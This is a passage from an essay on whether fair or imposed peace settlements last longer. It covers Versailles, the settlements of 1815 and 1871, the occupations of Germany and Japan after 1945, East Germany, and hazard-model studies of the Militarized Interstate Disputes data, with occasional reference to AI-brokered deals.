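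In the Locarno treaties of 1925, Germany voluntarily accepted its western borders and the demilitarised Rhineland, and it joined the League of Nations in 1926. Allied arms inspectors left in January 1927, while the German army was secretly training with banned weapons in the Soviet Union. The Young Plan of 1929 reduced reparations again and ended foreign supervision of German finances, although it stretched the payments to 1988. The last Allied troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, five years early.

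Hitler and other nationalists forced a referendum on the Young Plan in December 1929. Their bill rejected war guilt and would have made ministers who signed the plan liable to prosecution for treason. It needed the votes of half the electorate and received about 14 per cent. Most opponents stayed at home because that was the easiest way to defeat the bill, so the result understates how many Germans disliked the treaty. Still, few were ready to risk a break with the Allies over the treaty.

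The Depression ended reparations. After 1930 German governments could no longer borrow abroad to pay them, and nobody was willing to occupy the Ruhr again to enforce payment. In June 1931 President Hoover proposed suspending payments between governments, and at Lausanne in July 1932 the Allies in practice gave up reparations. That December the main powers also accepted in principle Germany's claim to equal rights in armaments.

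When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, Germany was no longer paying reparations, and the foreign garrisons and arms inspectors had left. The territorial losses, the limits on its forces and the demilitarisation of the Rhineland remained. The concessions had not calmed German opposition to the settlement, which suggests that harsh terms alone had not caused it. Most of the concessions followed a default, a crisis or years of pressure, so German voters had little reason to take them as signs of goodwill, and nationalists could argue that more pressure would win more concessions.

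### Rearmament and the Rhineland

Hitler took Germany out of the League in October 1933 and announced an air force and conscription in March 1935. Britain, France and Italy protested together in April. Two months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's, far beyond the limits of Versailles. On 7 March 1936 about 20,000 German troops entered the demilitarised zone. The French army was much larger, but its commanders told ministers that they could not act without a general mobilisation, and Britain would not support one.

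Many people in Britain thought that Germany was only taking back control of its own land. Keynes had helped form this opinion. *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* had sold more than 100,000 copies by August 1920, and according to the Marshall Library's page on the book, his view of the treaty as brutal became general in Britain. The people who had to enforce the treaty stopped believing in it, and this may have mattered as much as German resentment. But Keynes cannot have been the only cause. Marks attributes British reluctance to enforce the treaty to trade and to an old habit of siding against whichever continental power seemed strongest, and by 1936 few British or French voters wanted another war for any reason.

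The Rhineland also offers a rough test of whether consent makes terms last. Germany accepted the demilitarised zone under threat at Versailles in 1919 and by negotiation at Locarno in 1925. The ministers who negotiated Locarno kept to it, but Hitler broke both treaties, citing a new treaty between France and the Soviet Union. A new government may feel no obligation to keep an agreement that its predecessor considered legitimate.

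### What turned voters to the Nazis

Resentment of the treaty cannot by itself explain Hitler's rise, because support for the Nazi Party did not surge until 1930, eleven years after the treaty was signed. The party won just over 2 per cent of the vote in 1928, when Germany was making its Dawes payments in full. It won 18.3 per cent in September 1930 and 37.3 per cent on 31 July 1932, three weeks after the agreement at Lausanne. The resentment may still have influenced where angry voters turned.

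Galofré-Vilà and colleagues tested a later cause, the spending cuts and tax rises that Heinrich Brüning imposed by emergency decree as chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932. Between 1930 and 1932, real spending fell by 14 per cent at the national level and 8 per cent in the states. The researchers collected spending data for 98 cities and tax data for 1,024 districts, and followed the same places through the four elections from 1930 to 1933. This removes the effect of local characteristics that did not change, such as religion.

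Among the cities, spending one standard deviation higher was associated with a Nazi vote share 0.42 standard deviations lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.68), after controlling for unemployment and economic output. Across the study's measures, one standard deviation more austerity was associated with a Nazi vote share a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher.

Local politicians might have cut most where the economy was collapsing, in which case the slump, not austerity, would explain the Nazi vote. The researchers therefore looked at how much of each city's budget had come from national transfers in 1929. Cities that had relied more on transfers lost more when Brüning cut them, whatever their local politics. This method gave a slightly larger effect, 0.68 standard deviations compared with 0.55. The researchers also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides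 of state borders, which had similar economies but different state budgets. Where austerity was one standard deviation higher on one side, the Nazi vote share tended to be 0.28 standard deviations higher. Tax rises had the strongest effect in rural districts and where many people were civil servants or self-employed. Unemployed workers more often turned to the Communists.

These effects are large, but much of the Nazi vote had other causes. The change in a city's total spending has a correlation of −0.32 with the rise in its Nazi vote between 1930 and July 1932, so on its own it accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The design also cannot measure any effect Versailles had on the whole country, because it compares districts with one another and the treaty applied to all of them.

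Some of the austerity was a result of the treaty. Brüning believed that visible suffering would win Germany sympathy abroad and help end reparations. But Germany would have had to make some cuts anyway once it could not borrow, and Brüning issued two of his harshest decrees in October and December 1931, after Hoover's suspension of payments. Ritschl, in *The German Transfer Problem, 1920-1933*, describes some attempts to blame reparations for the severity of Germany's Depression as simplistic.

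Other countries had slumps without having the Versailles terms imposed on them. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) compared 171 elections in 28 countries and found that right-wing extremists gained most where slumps lasted.

The war also changed how Germans voted. *War and Nationalism*, by De Juan, Haass and colleagues, used records of 7.5 million dead or wounded German soldiers and found more support for nationalist parties in counties where a larger share of the casualties had died. *Loose Cannons*, a study of veterans, found that each extra percentage point of veterans in a constituency's population was associated with an additional 1.2-point rise in its vote for the right compared with pre-war elections. A generous peace might have given these voters less to be angry about, but it could not have undone the defeat or the deaths.

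The treaty probably played a secondary part in Hitler's rise. It gave him a complaint that nearly every German party shared, and reparations made Brüning's policy harsher than it might have been. But most voters ignored Hitler until the economy failed.

### France after 1815 and 1871

The powers that defeated Napoleon in 1814 let France keep its borders of 1792 and did not ask it to pay an indemnity. Napoleon was back in Paris within ten months. After Waterloo, the victors took a little more territory, demanded 700 million francs and stationed 150,000 troops in France at French expense. France paid, and the troops left in 1818, two years early. The other powers also admitted France to their regular conferences. The great powers did not fight one another again for almost four decades.

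The peace made with France after Napoleon's defeat is often held up as a model of a wise peace, and its terms were mild after more than 20 years of war. But the mildest version, that of 1814, failed at once. The 1815 version, which lasted, combined limited demands with an occupation and an alliance of four powers that promised to act together if France attacked again. Those powers also had a French king who owed them his throne, while the Allies of 1919 left an unpopular peace to a new German republic. The French still resented the 1815 settlement, and Napoleon III publicly denounced it.

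The peace of 1871 was harsher. Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine, demanded 5 billion francs and kept troops in France until it received the money. France borrowed heavily and finished paying by September 1873, about six months early. Keynes thought the comparison with 1919 was misleading. He put the French indemnity at £200 million, a tenth of the most he thought Germany could pay, and argued that the burden of paying grows faster than the amount owed. France also had good credit and a clear incentive to pay, because doing so would end the occupation.

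The French paid promptly but still resented the settlement. Brandt notes in *Versailles, Treaty of* (2021) that when President Poincaré opened the Paris Peace Conference on 18 January 1919, he reminded the delegates that the victors of 1871 had proclaimed the German Empire on the same date. Yet the settlement had lasted 43 years, because Germany stayed strong enough to defend it and France did not try to overturn it alone.

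### Fairness and the power to enforce

While the Allies were strong, they never offered Germany fair terms. They eased the treaty as they lost the money, unity and will to enforce it, so every concession was also a sign of weakness. That makes it impossible to know from this case whether an early and generous peace would have lasted. Keynes's proposed revision might not have been enough, because it covered only reparations, coal and iron, and tariffs, and left most of the new borders in place. Germany might have paid its instalments willingly and still demanded land from Poland.

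The history supports part of the optimists' reply. Germans who thought the terms unjust made them harder to enforce, and British voters who also thought them unjust made enforcement less likely. The Allies would probably have lost little by announcing the real bill of 50 billion marks instead of a nominal 132 billion, except that some of their own governments might have fallen. A strong party usually includes people with different interests, and a minister who expects to lose office over fair terms may choose harsh ones even if he knows they will fail.

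All of this depended on enforcement being a burden for the victors and on Germany being able to recover. A victor that expected to stay stronger could conclude from 1871 and 1919 that it should keep its army in place, as the Allies did in Germany after 1945.

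## The settlements with Germany and Japan after 1945

After 1945 the victors occupied Germany and Japan, disarmed them completely and could enforce almost any terms, a power the Allies of 1919 had soon lost. The United States began with a harsh policy for Germany and a strict one for Japan, yet within about three years it was spending heavily to rebuild both. American officials did worry about resistance, as optimists about fairer deals would expect, but they wrote more about the Soviet Union, the cost of feeding Germans and Europe's need for German goods.

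### What the victors imposed

President Roosevelt announced in January 1943 that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. He wanted to avoid a repeat of 1918, when Germany signed an armistice while its army was still on foreign soil, which let nationalists claim later that traitors at home had lost the war. In the *Statement by the Governments of the United States of America*, the four occupying powers gave each of their commanders "supreme authority" in his own zone, and Germany no longer had a government that could negotiate.

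Germany lost about a quarter of its 1937 territory, compared with a tenth at Versailles. About 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from that land and other parts of eastern Europe. The four occupation zones became two German states in 1949. Japan lost its empire, and the United States held Okinawa until 1972. In February 1946 the staff of General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, drafted a new constitution in about a week. The Japanese parliament passed it with modest changes.

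These terms have lasted. Associations of expelled Germans campaigned against the eastern border for decades, but no West German government could have moved it alone, and Germany confirmed it as permanent in 1990. Japan did not amend its constitution in the 75 years after it took effect. So people may keep terms that a winner dictated. The German border held even though millions of Germans thought it unjust.

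### From the Morgenthau Plan to the Marshall Plan

In September 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the American Treasury Secretary, proposed stripping the Ruhr of its industry and turning Germany into a largely agricultural country. He too had learned from the 1920s, so his plan ruled out yearly reparations payments and would have taken factories and land instead. Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a version that month, but Roosevelt backed away from the plan after it leaked to the newspapers.

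Some of Morgenthau's thinking survived in JCS 1067, the directive the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued to the American commander in Germany in the spring of 1945. According to the introduction to GHDI's *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* (1945), the German economy was to produce only enough to supply the occupation troops and give the population a basic livelihood. Living standards in the American zone were not to exceed those in neighbouring countries.

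The occupiers relaxed these rules in practice before Washington replaced them with a new directive, JCS 1779, on 15 July 1947. In the directive, as printed in USFET's *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947), a US Army publication, officials told General Lucius Clay, the military governor, that an orderly and prosperous Europe "requires the economic contributions of a stable and productive Germany". Germany still had to disarm and give up industrial plant as reparations, but after that its people would be free to develop their resources and live better. The United States also refused to pay for other countries' reparations by putting more of its own money into Germany. Also in July 1947, according to Fandom's *Morgenthau Plan*, the occupiers raised the limit on German steel from 25 to 50 per cent of pre-war capacity.

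From 1948 the Marshall Plan, the American programme for European recovery, provided western Europe with about $13 billion. West Germany received about $1.4 billion, much less than Britain or France. *The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2019) explains that, as part of the plan, the United States also asked countries that took Marshall aid to hold back their own claims on Germany until it had repaid the Americans. This may have helped West Germany as much as the aid did.

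### The London Debt Agreement

West Germany owed foreign creditors for pre-war bonds and loans, most of which the Nazis had defaulted on, and for American, British and French aid since 1945. On 27 February 1953 West Germany and its creditors agreed in London to cut the total by about half and give West Germany much longer to repay the rest. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane reports in an article for VoxEU that the United States cut its claim for post-war aid from $3.2 billion to $1.2 billion. The $2 billion it gave up was about a quarter of West Germany's foreign debt, but only about two weeks of American defence spending in 1953.

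The negotiators started from what West Germany could pay without hurting its people or its recovery. Guinnane (2004), in *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung*, contrasts this with the Reparation Commission's approach in 1921. The negotiators limited some payments according to German export earnings, and West Germany could ask for new talks if the burden became too great. To address an old suspicion that Germany was making itself too poor to pay, they made some of the interest due only if the country reunited, which no West German government could easily bring about or prevent. Germany issued bonds for this debt in October 1990, and the last instalment fell due on 3 October 2010, as The Moscow Times (2010) reported.

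The London agreement was a negotiated settlement, although Allied troops were still in West Germany. Allied officials made it clear that they would not end the occupation, and that West Germany could expect no new private credit, until it dealt with its debts. The German parliament at first refused to ratify the agreement.

Part of the generosity came at other people's expense. Guinnane notes that the American government had pressed bankers to float the Dawes Loan in 1924, with a promise that investors would be paid first. In 1953 the government quietly ignored that promise, so private bondholders bore some of the cost of a change in foreign policy. The agreement also left out claims for damage from the Second World War, and countries that Germany had occupied had to wait for their money.

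Galofré-Vilà and colleagues also find that the relief allowed West Germany to spend more on social programmes. West Germany kept to the terms and paid some of the debt early, as the optimists' reply predicts of a debtor with fair terms. But its economy more than doubled during the 1950s, which made the payments easy. The government also wanted foreign credit, full sovereignty and American protection, which gave it good reasons to pay regardless of whether it thought the terms were fair.

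### Japan's reverse course

Some American officials favoured a mild peace with Japan well before the Cold War. In 1944 they drafted the State Department's *The Post-War Objectives of the United States in Regard to Japan*, which divided policy into three periods, beginning with "stern" enforcement of the surrender. A senior committee attacked the draft as too lenient. The revised version still tended towards conciliation, according to the National Diet Library's *Military Defeat and Efforts to Reform the Constitution*.

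MacArthur at first concentrated on reform. His administration bought out landlords, legalised trade unions, began breaking up the great business groups and barred about 200,000 people from public life. Recovery had become a goal in Washington by March 1947, when an official sent his superiors a plan to make Japan self-sustaining by 1950 (described in Martin, 1947, *A Positive Economic Program for Japan*). Early in 1948 George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, visited Tokyo and reported that MacArthur's policies had left Japan "vulnerable to Communist pressures" (quoted in The Diplomat, 2015).

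President Truman approved a new policy towards Japan, NSC 13/2, on 9 October 1948. According to the National Diet Library's summary, NSC 13/2 recommended non-punitive peace terms, a stronger police force, long-term American control of Okinawa and the return of former politicians and businessmen to public life. Historians call the change the "reverse course". In *United States Policy Towards Japan*, the Australian diplomat Makin (1948) relayed reports of "eager and optimistic discussion" among the Japanese.

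The settlement was hard on many people in Japan, even though its terms were generous to the country. The occupation took away public employees' right to strike in 1948 and later drove thousands of suspected communists from their jobs. The new policy also alarmed other Asian countries, which had suffered under Japanese occupation and now saw the United States cutting back the reparations they expected.

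Japan signed a peace treaty with 48 countries at San Francisco on 8 September 1951. John Foster Dulles, who negotiated it for the United States, had worked on reparations at Versailles as a young lawyer. The treaty set no total for reparations. It acknowledged that Japan ought to pay for the damage it had done but could not afford to pay for all of it, and left the countries Japan had occupied to negotiate separately. Four of them eventually settled for a total of about $1 billion. A security treaty signed the same day let the United States keep bases in Japan. It also let American troops help put down large riots stirred up by a foreign power, if the Japanese government asked. The two governments dropped that clause when they revised the treaty in 1960.

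### Revolt, cooperation and rivalry

Both occupations met almost no armed resistance. A 1948 US strategic review, published by the State Department, describes the combat force in Japan as "of almost negligible proportions" and unable to fight on the ground there on any considerable scale. The United States would have kept more soldiers there if it had expected an uprising.

Fear of resistance helped produce one large concession, the decision not to try Emperor Hirohito. In January 1946 MacArthur warned Washington that a trial might require keeping at least a million troops in Japan for years. He had reason to exaggerate, because he governed through Japanese officials and found the emperor useful. Still, he was making the same argument as optimists about AI-brokered deals, that powerful parties gain stability by making concessions.

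The same fear of unrest justified much less in Germany. Even under JCS 1067, the harsh US occupation directive, the army could bring in supplies to prevent starvation, disease or unrest that might endanger its troops. Fear of unrest alone gave the army a reason to supply food, but not to reopen steelworks.

The cost of feeding Germany changed American minds. In February 1947 former President Herbert Hoover proposed sending $384 million worth of food over six months and $567 million worth in the following financial year, according to *At Lowest Level*, a newspaper report from Washington. The United States and Britain would each pay half, about $475 million, and recover it from German exports before anyone received reparations. A month later Hoover wrote another report, on promoting those exports. In its full title, given in Fandom's *The President's Economic Mission to Germany and Austria*,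 relief for American taxpayers comes before the recovery of Europe. The Americans had this expense only because they were unwilling to let Germans starve, and a crueller victor could have avoided it by sending no food.

Europe also needed German goods. Szymczak (1947), a member of the Federal Reserve Board, gave the example of the Netherlands, which had traded vegetables for German steel and machinery before the war. While that trade remained broken, Americans had to lend the Dutch money for American machines and send scarce food to Germany. Troops could guard a steelworks or a mine, but they could not easily make people work well there. In 1947 the British offered Ruhr miners extra food and scarce consumer goods for digging more coal, and output rose. The need for willing cooperation gave the victors a reason to improve German living standards even if no Germans rioted.

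The Soviet Union gave American officials another reason to offer the defeated countries better terms. In March 1946 Clay warned his superiors that Germans would not choose democracy on 1,000 calories a day over communism on 1,500. A rival power improves the weak party's fallback in bargaining, because a people that dislikes one power's terms can look to the other for better ones. Fearey (1946) made a similar point that April in *Reappraisal of United States Security Interests and Policies in Regard to Japan*. The Japanese were friendlier to the United States than to any other power, but lasting hardship could reverse this if they blamed it on American policy. Fearey was worried about legitimacy, and feared that Japan would turn against the United States and towards the Soviet Union.

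American officials disagreed about how real the danger was. The diplomat John Davies warned that the Soviet Union would probably capture Japan sooner or later if America left without securing its position there. His colleague John Emmerson thought the threat insignificant (Mach 2018, *Before Vietnam*). The lenient plans of 1944 and the food bill of 1947 also show that rivalry with the Soviet Union was not the only motive, but that rivalry explains the scale of what followed. Guinnane argues that by 1953 western strategists cared more about tying West Germany to their alliance than about unpaid debts. He adds that West Germany was the only defaulting country important enough to expect such help.

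### East Germany

The Soviet Union treated its part of Germany very differently. It dismantled perhaps a third of the industrial capacity in its zone, took over about 200 large firms and claimed part of East German output until the end of 1953. These terms were harsh but not necessarily unjust, because the Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war and had a stronger claim to compensation than the United States.

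In the spring of 1953 the East German government ordered workers to produce 10 per cent more for the same pay. Tens of thousands of people were already leaving for the West every month. On 17 June strikes and protests spread to several hundred towns, and perhaps a million people took part. Soviet tanks crushed the uprising, mostly within a day or two, and at least 55 people died.

The rising failed, but the government withdrew the new work quotas. In August Moscow cancelled the remaining reparations, worth about $2.5 billion, and promised to return most of the firms it still held. The rising may not have been the only cause of these concessions, since Soviet leaders had already ordered a milder policy in early June because so many people were leaving. In either case, East Germans won easier terms because they could strike or go west, which gave Moscow a strategic reason to treat them better.

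About 2.7 million people left East Germany between its founding in 1949 and August 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. After that, the government no longer had to offer doctors and engineers a life good enough to make them stay. By 1989 the secret police had grown to about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million. The government had partly replaced concessions with enforcement. The workforce was less productive than West Germany's, although central planning was probably more to blame for that than resentment.

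The order lasted 40 years. In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made it known that his troops would not rescue the East German government, and about 340,000 of them stayed in their barracks while crowds filled the streets. The government opened the Wall on 9 November, the ruling party lost a free election in March 1990, and the state ceased to exist on 3 October. Four decades of obedience had given the order little legitimacy. Yet this settlement lasted more than twice as long as the military clauses of Versailles, and it ended when the Soviet Union stopped defending an empire it could no longer easily afford.

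### A victor that needs nothing from the loser

A victor that had no use for the loser's labour, goods or soldiers, and no rival that might win the loser over, would have no reason to restore the trade in Dutch vegetables and German steel, or to forgive a debt for the sake of an alliance. The cost of food would matter only if the victor refused to let people starve, and it would be refusing for moral reasons. Fear of revolt would remain a reason for generosity only if revolts were hard to suppress. Needing a million soldiers to keep order is a strong reason to spare an emperor, but a victor that could keep order with far fewer would have much less reason to spare him.

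The memory of Versailles would still matter, because it was about what a defeated country might do after the victors left. Roosevelt told Stalin at Yalta in February 1945 that American troops would probably stay in Europe for no more than two years. A victor that expects to leave needs terms that the loser will keep after the victor has gone, even if it wants nothing else from the loser. This reason for generosity applies only while the victor doubts that it can enforce its terms indefinitely.

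## Imposed and negotiated settlements of wars between states

Germany overturned the peace that the victors dictated in 1919 but kept the one they dictated after 1945, so these two cases cannot show which result is more usual. Political scientists have looked for the general pattern in records of thousands of armed disputes between states since 1816. Their main finding is that imposed settlements, whose terms the winner dictated, have tended to last longer than negotiated ones. This seems to count against the idea that fairer deals are more stable. But the records mostly identify who set the terms and seldom describe them, so they are a poor test of whether fairness helps.

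### Peace by empire and prudence in victory

In 1984 the political scientist Zeev Maoz tested two theories about what keeps the peace after a dispute. According to "peace by empire", a decisive victory followed by dictated terms brings calm, because the loser knows it cannot win and the winner has what it wanted. According to "prudence in victory", balanced outcomes last longer, because a winner that presses its advantage leaves the loser waiting for revenge. Keynes's strategic case against the Versailles terms and the optimists' reply are both close to the second theory.

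Maoz studied a random sample of serious disputes between states from 1816 to 1976. The stability of relations afterwards depended on who had won and how the dispute had ended, in a pattern that fitted "peace by empire" and contradicted "prudence in victory". He also found that winners often had to start new disputes to preserve their gains, even when they had imposed the terms. A dictated peace could thus be more stable than a balanced one and still require the winner to threaten or fight occasionally. An adviser to a strong party should count those later confrontations as a drawback of harsh terms.

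### Counting the years until the next clash

Most later studies use the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, which lists threats, displays and uses of force between states since 1816, including naval demonstrations as well as wars. Researchers break each dispute into pairs of opposing states, so a war of two states against three yields six pairs. For each pair, they measure the time from the end of the dispute until the same two states clash again.

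A simple average of these times would mislead, because many pairs of states are still at peace when the data end. If two states settled in 1995 and were still at peace in 2001, we know only that their peace lasted at least six years. Leaving such pairs out would discard many of the successes. Hazard models solve the problem by looking at one year at a time. The hazard is the risk that a pair still at peace at the start of a year will clash before it ends.

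Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly hazard is 10 per cent after negotiated settlements and 5 per cent after imposed ones. After ten years, about 35 per cent of the negotiated settlements and 60 per cent of the imposed ones would still hold. After 25 years, the figures would be 7 and 28 per cent. Real models use the same kind of hazard and estimate how much a factor such as the type of settlement multiplies it, while holding constant other factors that might matter, such as the two states' relative strength.

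The usual proportional hazards model assumes that a factor multiplies the risk of war by the same amount in the first year and the thirtieth. But resentment could fade as the people who fought the war die, or become more dangerous as the loser rearms. The model also assumes that every pair of states will eventually clash again. Williford, in *Using the Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, points out that many political scientists ignore this assumption, and recommends a model that allows some cases never to have the event. Medical statisticians use such models to distinguish cured patients from those who have not relapsed yet. Settlements pose a similar problem, because one that only postponed the next war can look for decades like one that ended the quarrel.

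### Why dictated terms might last longer

Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush argued in 2003 that peace should last longer after an imposed settlement than after a negotiated one. After an imposed settlement, only the loser has a strong reason to want change, so peace holds as long as the winner can deter the loser. After a negotiated settlement, each side has given something up and may want it back, so each must deter the other. They tested this prediction with hazard models of disputes since 1816, and the results supported it.

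Senese and Quackenbush argue that a compromise can leave both states dissatisfied, while an imposed settlement leaves only one dissatisfied. Optimists, by contrast, expect a compromise to satisfy both sides well enough that neither attacks.

In *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008) examined whether victory itself keeps the peace, regardless of who writes the terms, using 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. They distinguished the outcome of a dispute, such as a victory or a stalemate, from its settlement, which could be imposed, negotiated, or absent. The two often go together, but a state can win without dictating terms. When they included both in the same models, imposed settlements were the most stable and the type of outcome had no significant effect, so winning without a settlement did not reliably bring a longer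 peace.

*Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?*, a research project based at the University of Alabama, counts 416 pairs of states that negotiated a settlement between 1816 and 2001, only about 14 per cent of Quackenbush and Venteicher's total. Most disputes stop without the two states agreeing on anything, and the quarrel remains open. A comparison between imposed and negotiated terms therefore leaves out the most common ending.

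### When the winner and the loser trade

In *Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal*, Peterson and Quackenbush (2010) studied trade between former opponents from 1885 to 2000. More trade was associated with a longer peace after imposed settlements, but made no difference overall after negotiated settlements or when there was no settlement.

Trade might fail to prevent conflict because it gives each side leverage as well as a reason for restraint. A government can demand more if it knows that the other side fears losing export sales. A winner that has just dictated its terms presumably has fewer demands left to make, so the restraint may matter more.

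How trade affects relations between winner and loser matters for a strong party that needs something from a weak one. Peterson and Quackenbush estimated that the winner's dependence on trade made conflict more likely when the loser hardly depended on it, and less likely only as the loser's dependence rose. The first estimate deserves little weight, because no real pair of trading states reaches that extreme. But winners often had something to lose, since they depended on the trade more than the losers did in about 36 per cent of the yearly observations that followed an imposed settlement.

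Some of this apparent evidence for the value of willing cooperation may instead be evidence for the value of coercion. Peterson and Quackenbush mention that the Dutch, British and American commercial empires readily used force to open markets, and a loser that trades under threat of force is not cooperating willingly.

*From conflict to cooperation*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Missouri, gives the optimists somewhat better support. It links imposed settlements to more stable alliances, but negotiated settlements did more to prevent renewed conflict between former enemies who became allies. An ally is useful only if it will fight when called on, and negotiated terms may make that more likely. But former enemies who form an alliance probably share a new enemy, which could by itself explain the peace between them.

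### Terms that match the balance of power

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, argue that a ceasefire is in danger whenever one side believes that another war would get it better terms. Penalties, monitors and rewards can help, but they are often too weak to restrain a state that expects to gain by fighting. They found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail when outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop fighting. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistently gone one way, because both sides then knew roughly what more fighting would bring and could write terms to match.

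Suppose, for example, that two states dispute territory worth 100. The strong state has a 70 per cent chance of winning all of it in a new war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the strong state and 30 − 10 = 20 to the weak one. Both prefer peace if the strong state gets at least 60 and the weak state at least 20, so terms can last if they give the strong state between 60 and 80. The table shows how this range changes.

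| Situation | Strong state's chance of winning | Cost of war to the strong state | Cost of war to the weak state | Strong state's share under terms that can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the ceasefire | 70% | 10 | 10 | 60 to 80 |
| The strong state grows stronger | 90% | 10 | 10 | 80 to 100 |
| Outsiders will punish it for attacking | 70% | 25 | 10 | 45 to 80 |
| Overwhelming enforcement | 99% | 1 | 10 | 98 to 100 |

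In the first row, the strong state could take 65 instead of 80, and neither side would have a reason to fight. An equal split would not last, because the strong state could expect to gain 10 by attacking. Terms that are too fair for the balance of power may therefore fail because the strong party reopens them. This is a problem for the optimists' reply, which treats the weak party's resentment as the danger.

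The second row shows why terms that were right at first may later need revision. The strong state was satisfied with a share of 70 at the ceasefire, but it now expects 80 from a war. Similarly, after 1919 a recovering Germany faced terms that reflected its weakness at the armistice.

Werner and Yuen studied ceasefires that outsiders had forced on the combatants, so their findings may not apply to a strong state that gave half away because its advisers recommended it. The government that made that choice might feel no temptation to take it back. But its successor may have other advisers, and will inherit the same chance of winning.

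The optimists' mechanism, resentment of harsh terms, also fits this arithmetic. Suppose a harsh offer makes the weak state so angry that it values fighting back at 10, whatever the result. War is then worth 30 to it instead of 20, and the most the strong state can safely take falls from 80 to 70. Under overwhelming enforcement, in the last row, the same anger reduces what the strong state can take from 100 to 99. Resentment helps determine what renewed fighting would bring, so terms that match power may already include a concession for it. That concession becomes tiny when the weak side has almost no chance of winning.

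Pechenkina (2019), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, tested the effect of outside pressure again with new data on ceasefires from 1914 to 2001. Governments that press for peace may choose unusually difficult wars, so she compared ceasefires that were similar in other respects. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. She argues that any pressure tends to leave at least one side with worse terms than it thinks it could win by fighting, and that only severe pressure raises the losses from another war enough to deter that side. In the table's third row, an equal split becomes stable because attacking costs the strong state 25.

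One settlement between Israel and Egypt over the Sinai peninsula collapsed, and a later one lasted. Israel conquered most of Sinai within days in 1956 and withdrew by March 1957, largely because the United States insisted. United Nations troops then stood between the two armies. In May 1967 Egypt sent the troops away and closed the straits leading to Israel's southern port, and in June Israel took Sinai again. In 1979 Israel agreed by treaty to give back all of Sinai in exchange for peace and recognition, and that agreement has lasted more than 40 years.

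Israel had the stronger army and gave up the same land both times, but in 1979 it received something it valued and could not take by force. American aid to both countries also helped bring about the treaty, as did Egypt's attack in 1973, which had shown Israel how damaging another war might be. Optimists can reasonably count the treaty as a success for fairer terms, though those terms also fit the balance of power better than the territory each army held would suggest.

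### Whether a well-designed agreement helps

Fortna (2003) argued in *Scraps of Paper?* that the content of an agreement affects how long peace lasts, and that power alone does not decide it. Using hazard models, she found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, even after accounting for how decisive the victory was, the cost of the war and how strong the two sides were. Demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long peace lasted.

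Such measures work by making a surprise attack less worthwhile, showing each side what the other is doing and stopping accidents from growing into wars. They could also make an AI-brokered deal last, and Krier's proposed public records and automated audits serve a similar purpose. But a demilitarised zone can protect an unjust border as effectively as a just one. Fortna's evidence shows that a strong party may be able to secure stability by designing the agreement well, and it would then have less need to offer the weak party a larger share.

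*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) extended Fortna's data to cover ceasefires in wars between states from 1914 to 2001. It found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted, but that peace lasted longer when the victor replaced the loser's government. E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* cites this work as evidence that changing the regime is more reliable than sending peacekeepers.

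The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because they draw on different wars. Fortna studied ceasefires after 1945, while the other result covers a longer period that includes both world wars, after which the victors had far more freedom to remake the losers. Removing a government is also a drastic way to address the commitment problem, because the victor no longer has to trust the old rulers' promises.

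Lo and colleagues found that the benefit for peace lasted when the victor installed a democracy but faded over time when it installed a puppet. An analysis published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and security scholars, attributes the fading to changes of leader, after which the two governments' interests drift apart and old disputes return. Legitimacy may help explain why the benefit lasted under democracies, since a government that its people had chosen may have been more willing to keep the peace that came with it. But there are other reasons why democracies seldom fight each other, and the victor in these cases was often a democracy too.

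According to the same analysis, democracies imposed from abroad have often failed, and replacing a government greatly raises the risk of civil war. Peace between two governments can hold even while one of them is fighting a rebellion at home. The government that the United States and its allies helped establish in Afghanistan after 2001 collapsed in August 2021, as their troops were leaving.

### What "imposed" leaves out

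In an imposed settlement, one side decides the terms, but those terms can still be generous. The victors of 1945 decided almost everything in the western zones of Germany and later paid to rebuild them. Negotiated terms can also be very unequal. The farmer who sells clean air for £25,000 because a loan is due has signed a negotiated settlement, and a researcher using these categories would classify it as a compromise.

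*Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?* makes a similar criticism of the conflict research. Existing studies record whether states negotiated, but not whether they resolved the issue they were fighting over. If many talks ended in vague promises, negotiation would seem ineffective even if real compromises lasted very well. The project set out to record the content of all 416 negotiated settlements, along with any guarantors and means of enforcement, and later added the imposed settlements. According to its web page, the researchers have coded the settlements and are still cleaning the data.

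Power also makes imposed and negotiated settlements harder to compare, because a state strong enough to dictate terms one year is usually strong enough to deter a challenge the next. Statistical controls for relative strength help, but they typically rely on things that are easy to count, such as soldiers, steel production and population. By those measures France was still formidable in 1936, but it lacked the allies and the will to defend the Rhineland terms. If winners who impose terms are more willing to enforce them as well as stronger, the estimated effect of the settlement will include some of the effect of that willingness.

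States may also negotiate in the harder cases. Two evenly matched opponents who have fought to a standstill have to bargain because neither can dictate terms, and each can still hope to win next time. Their peace would be fragile under any terms. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023) describe a related problem in a theoretical model of two states that claim the same resource. In the model, war is destructive and prevents trade, but the winner no longer needs to arm afterwards. A settlement preserves trade, but both states keep armies and have to renegotiate it. This continuing rivalry could explain shorter peace after negotiation, even if the terms were perfectly fair.

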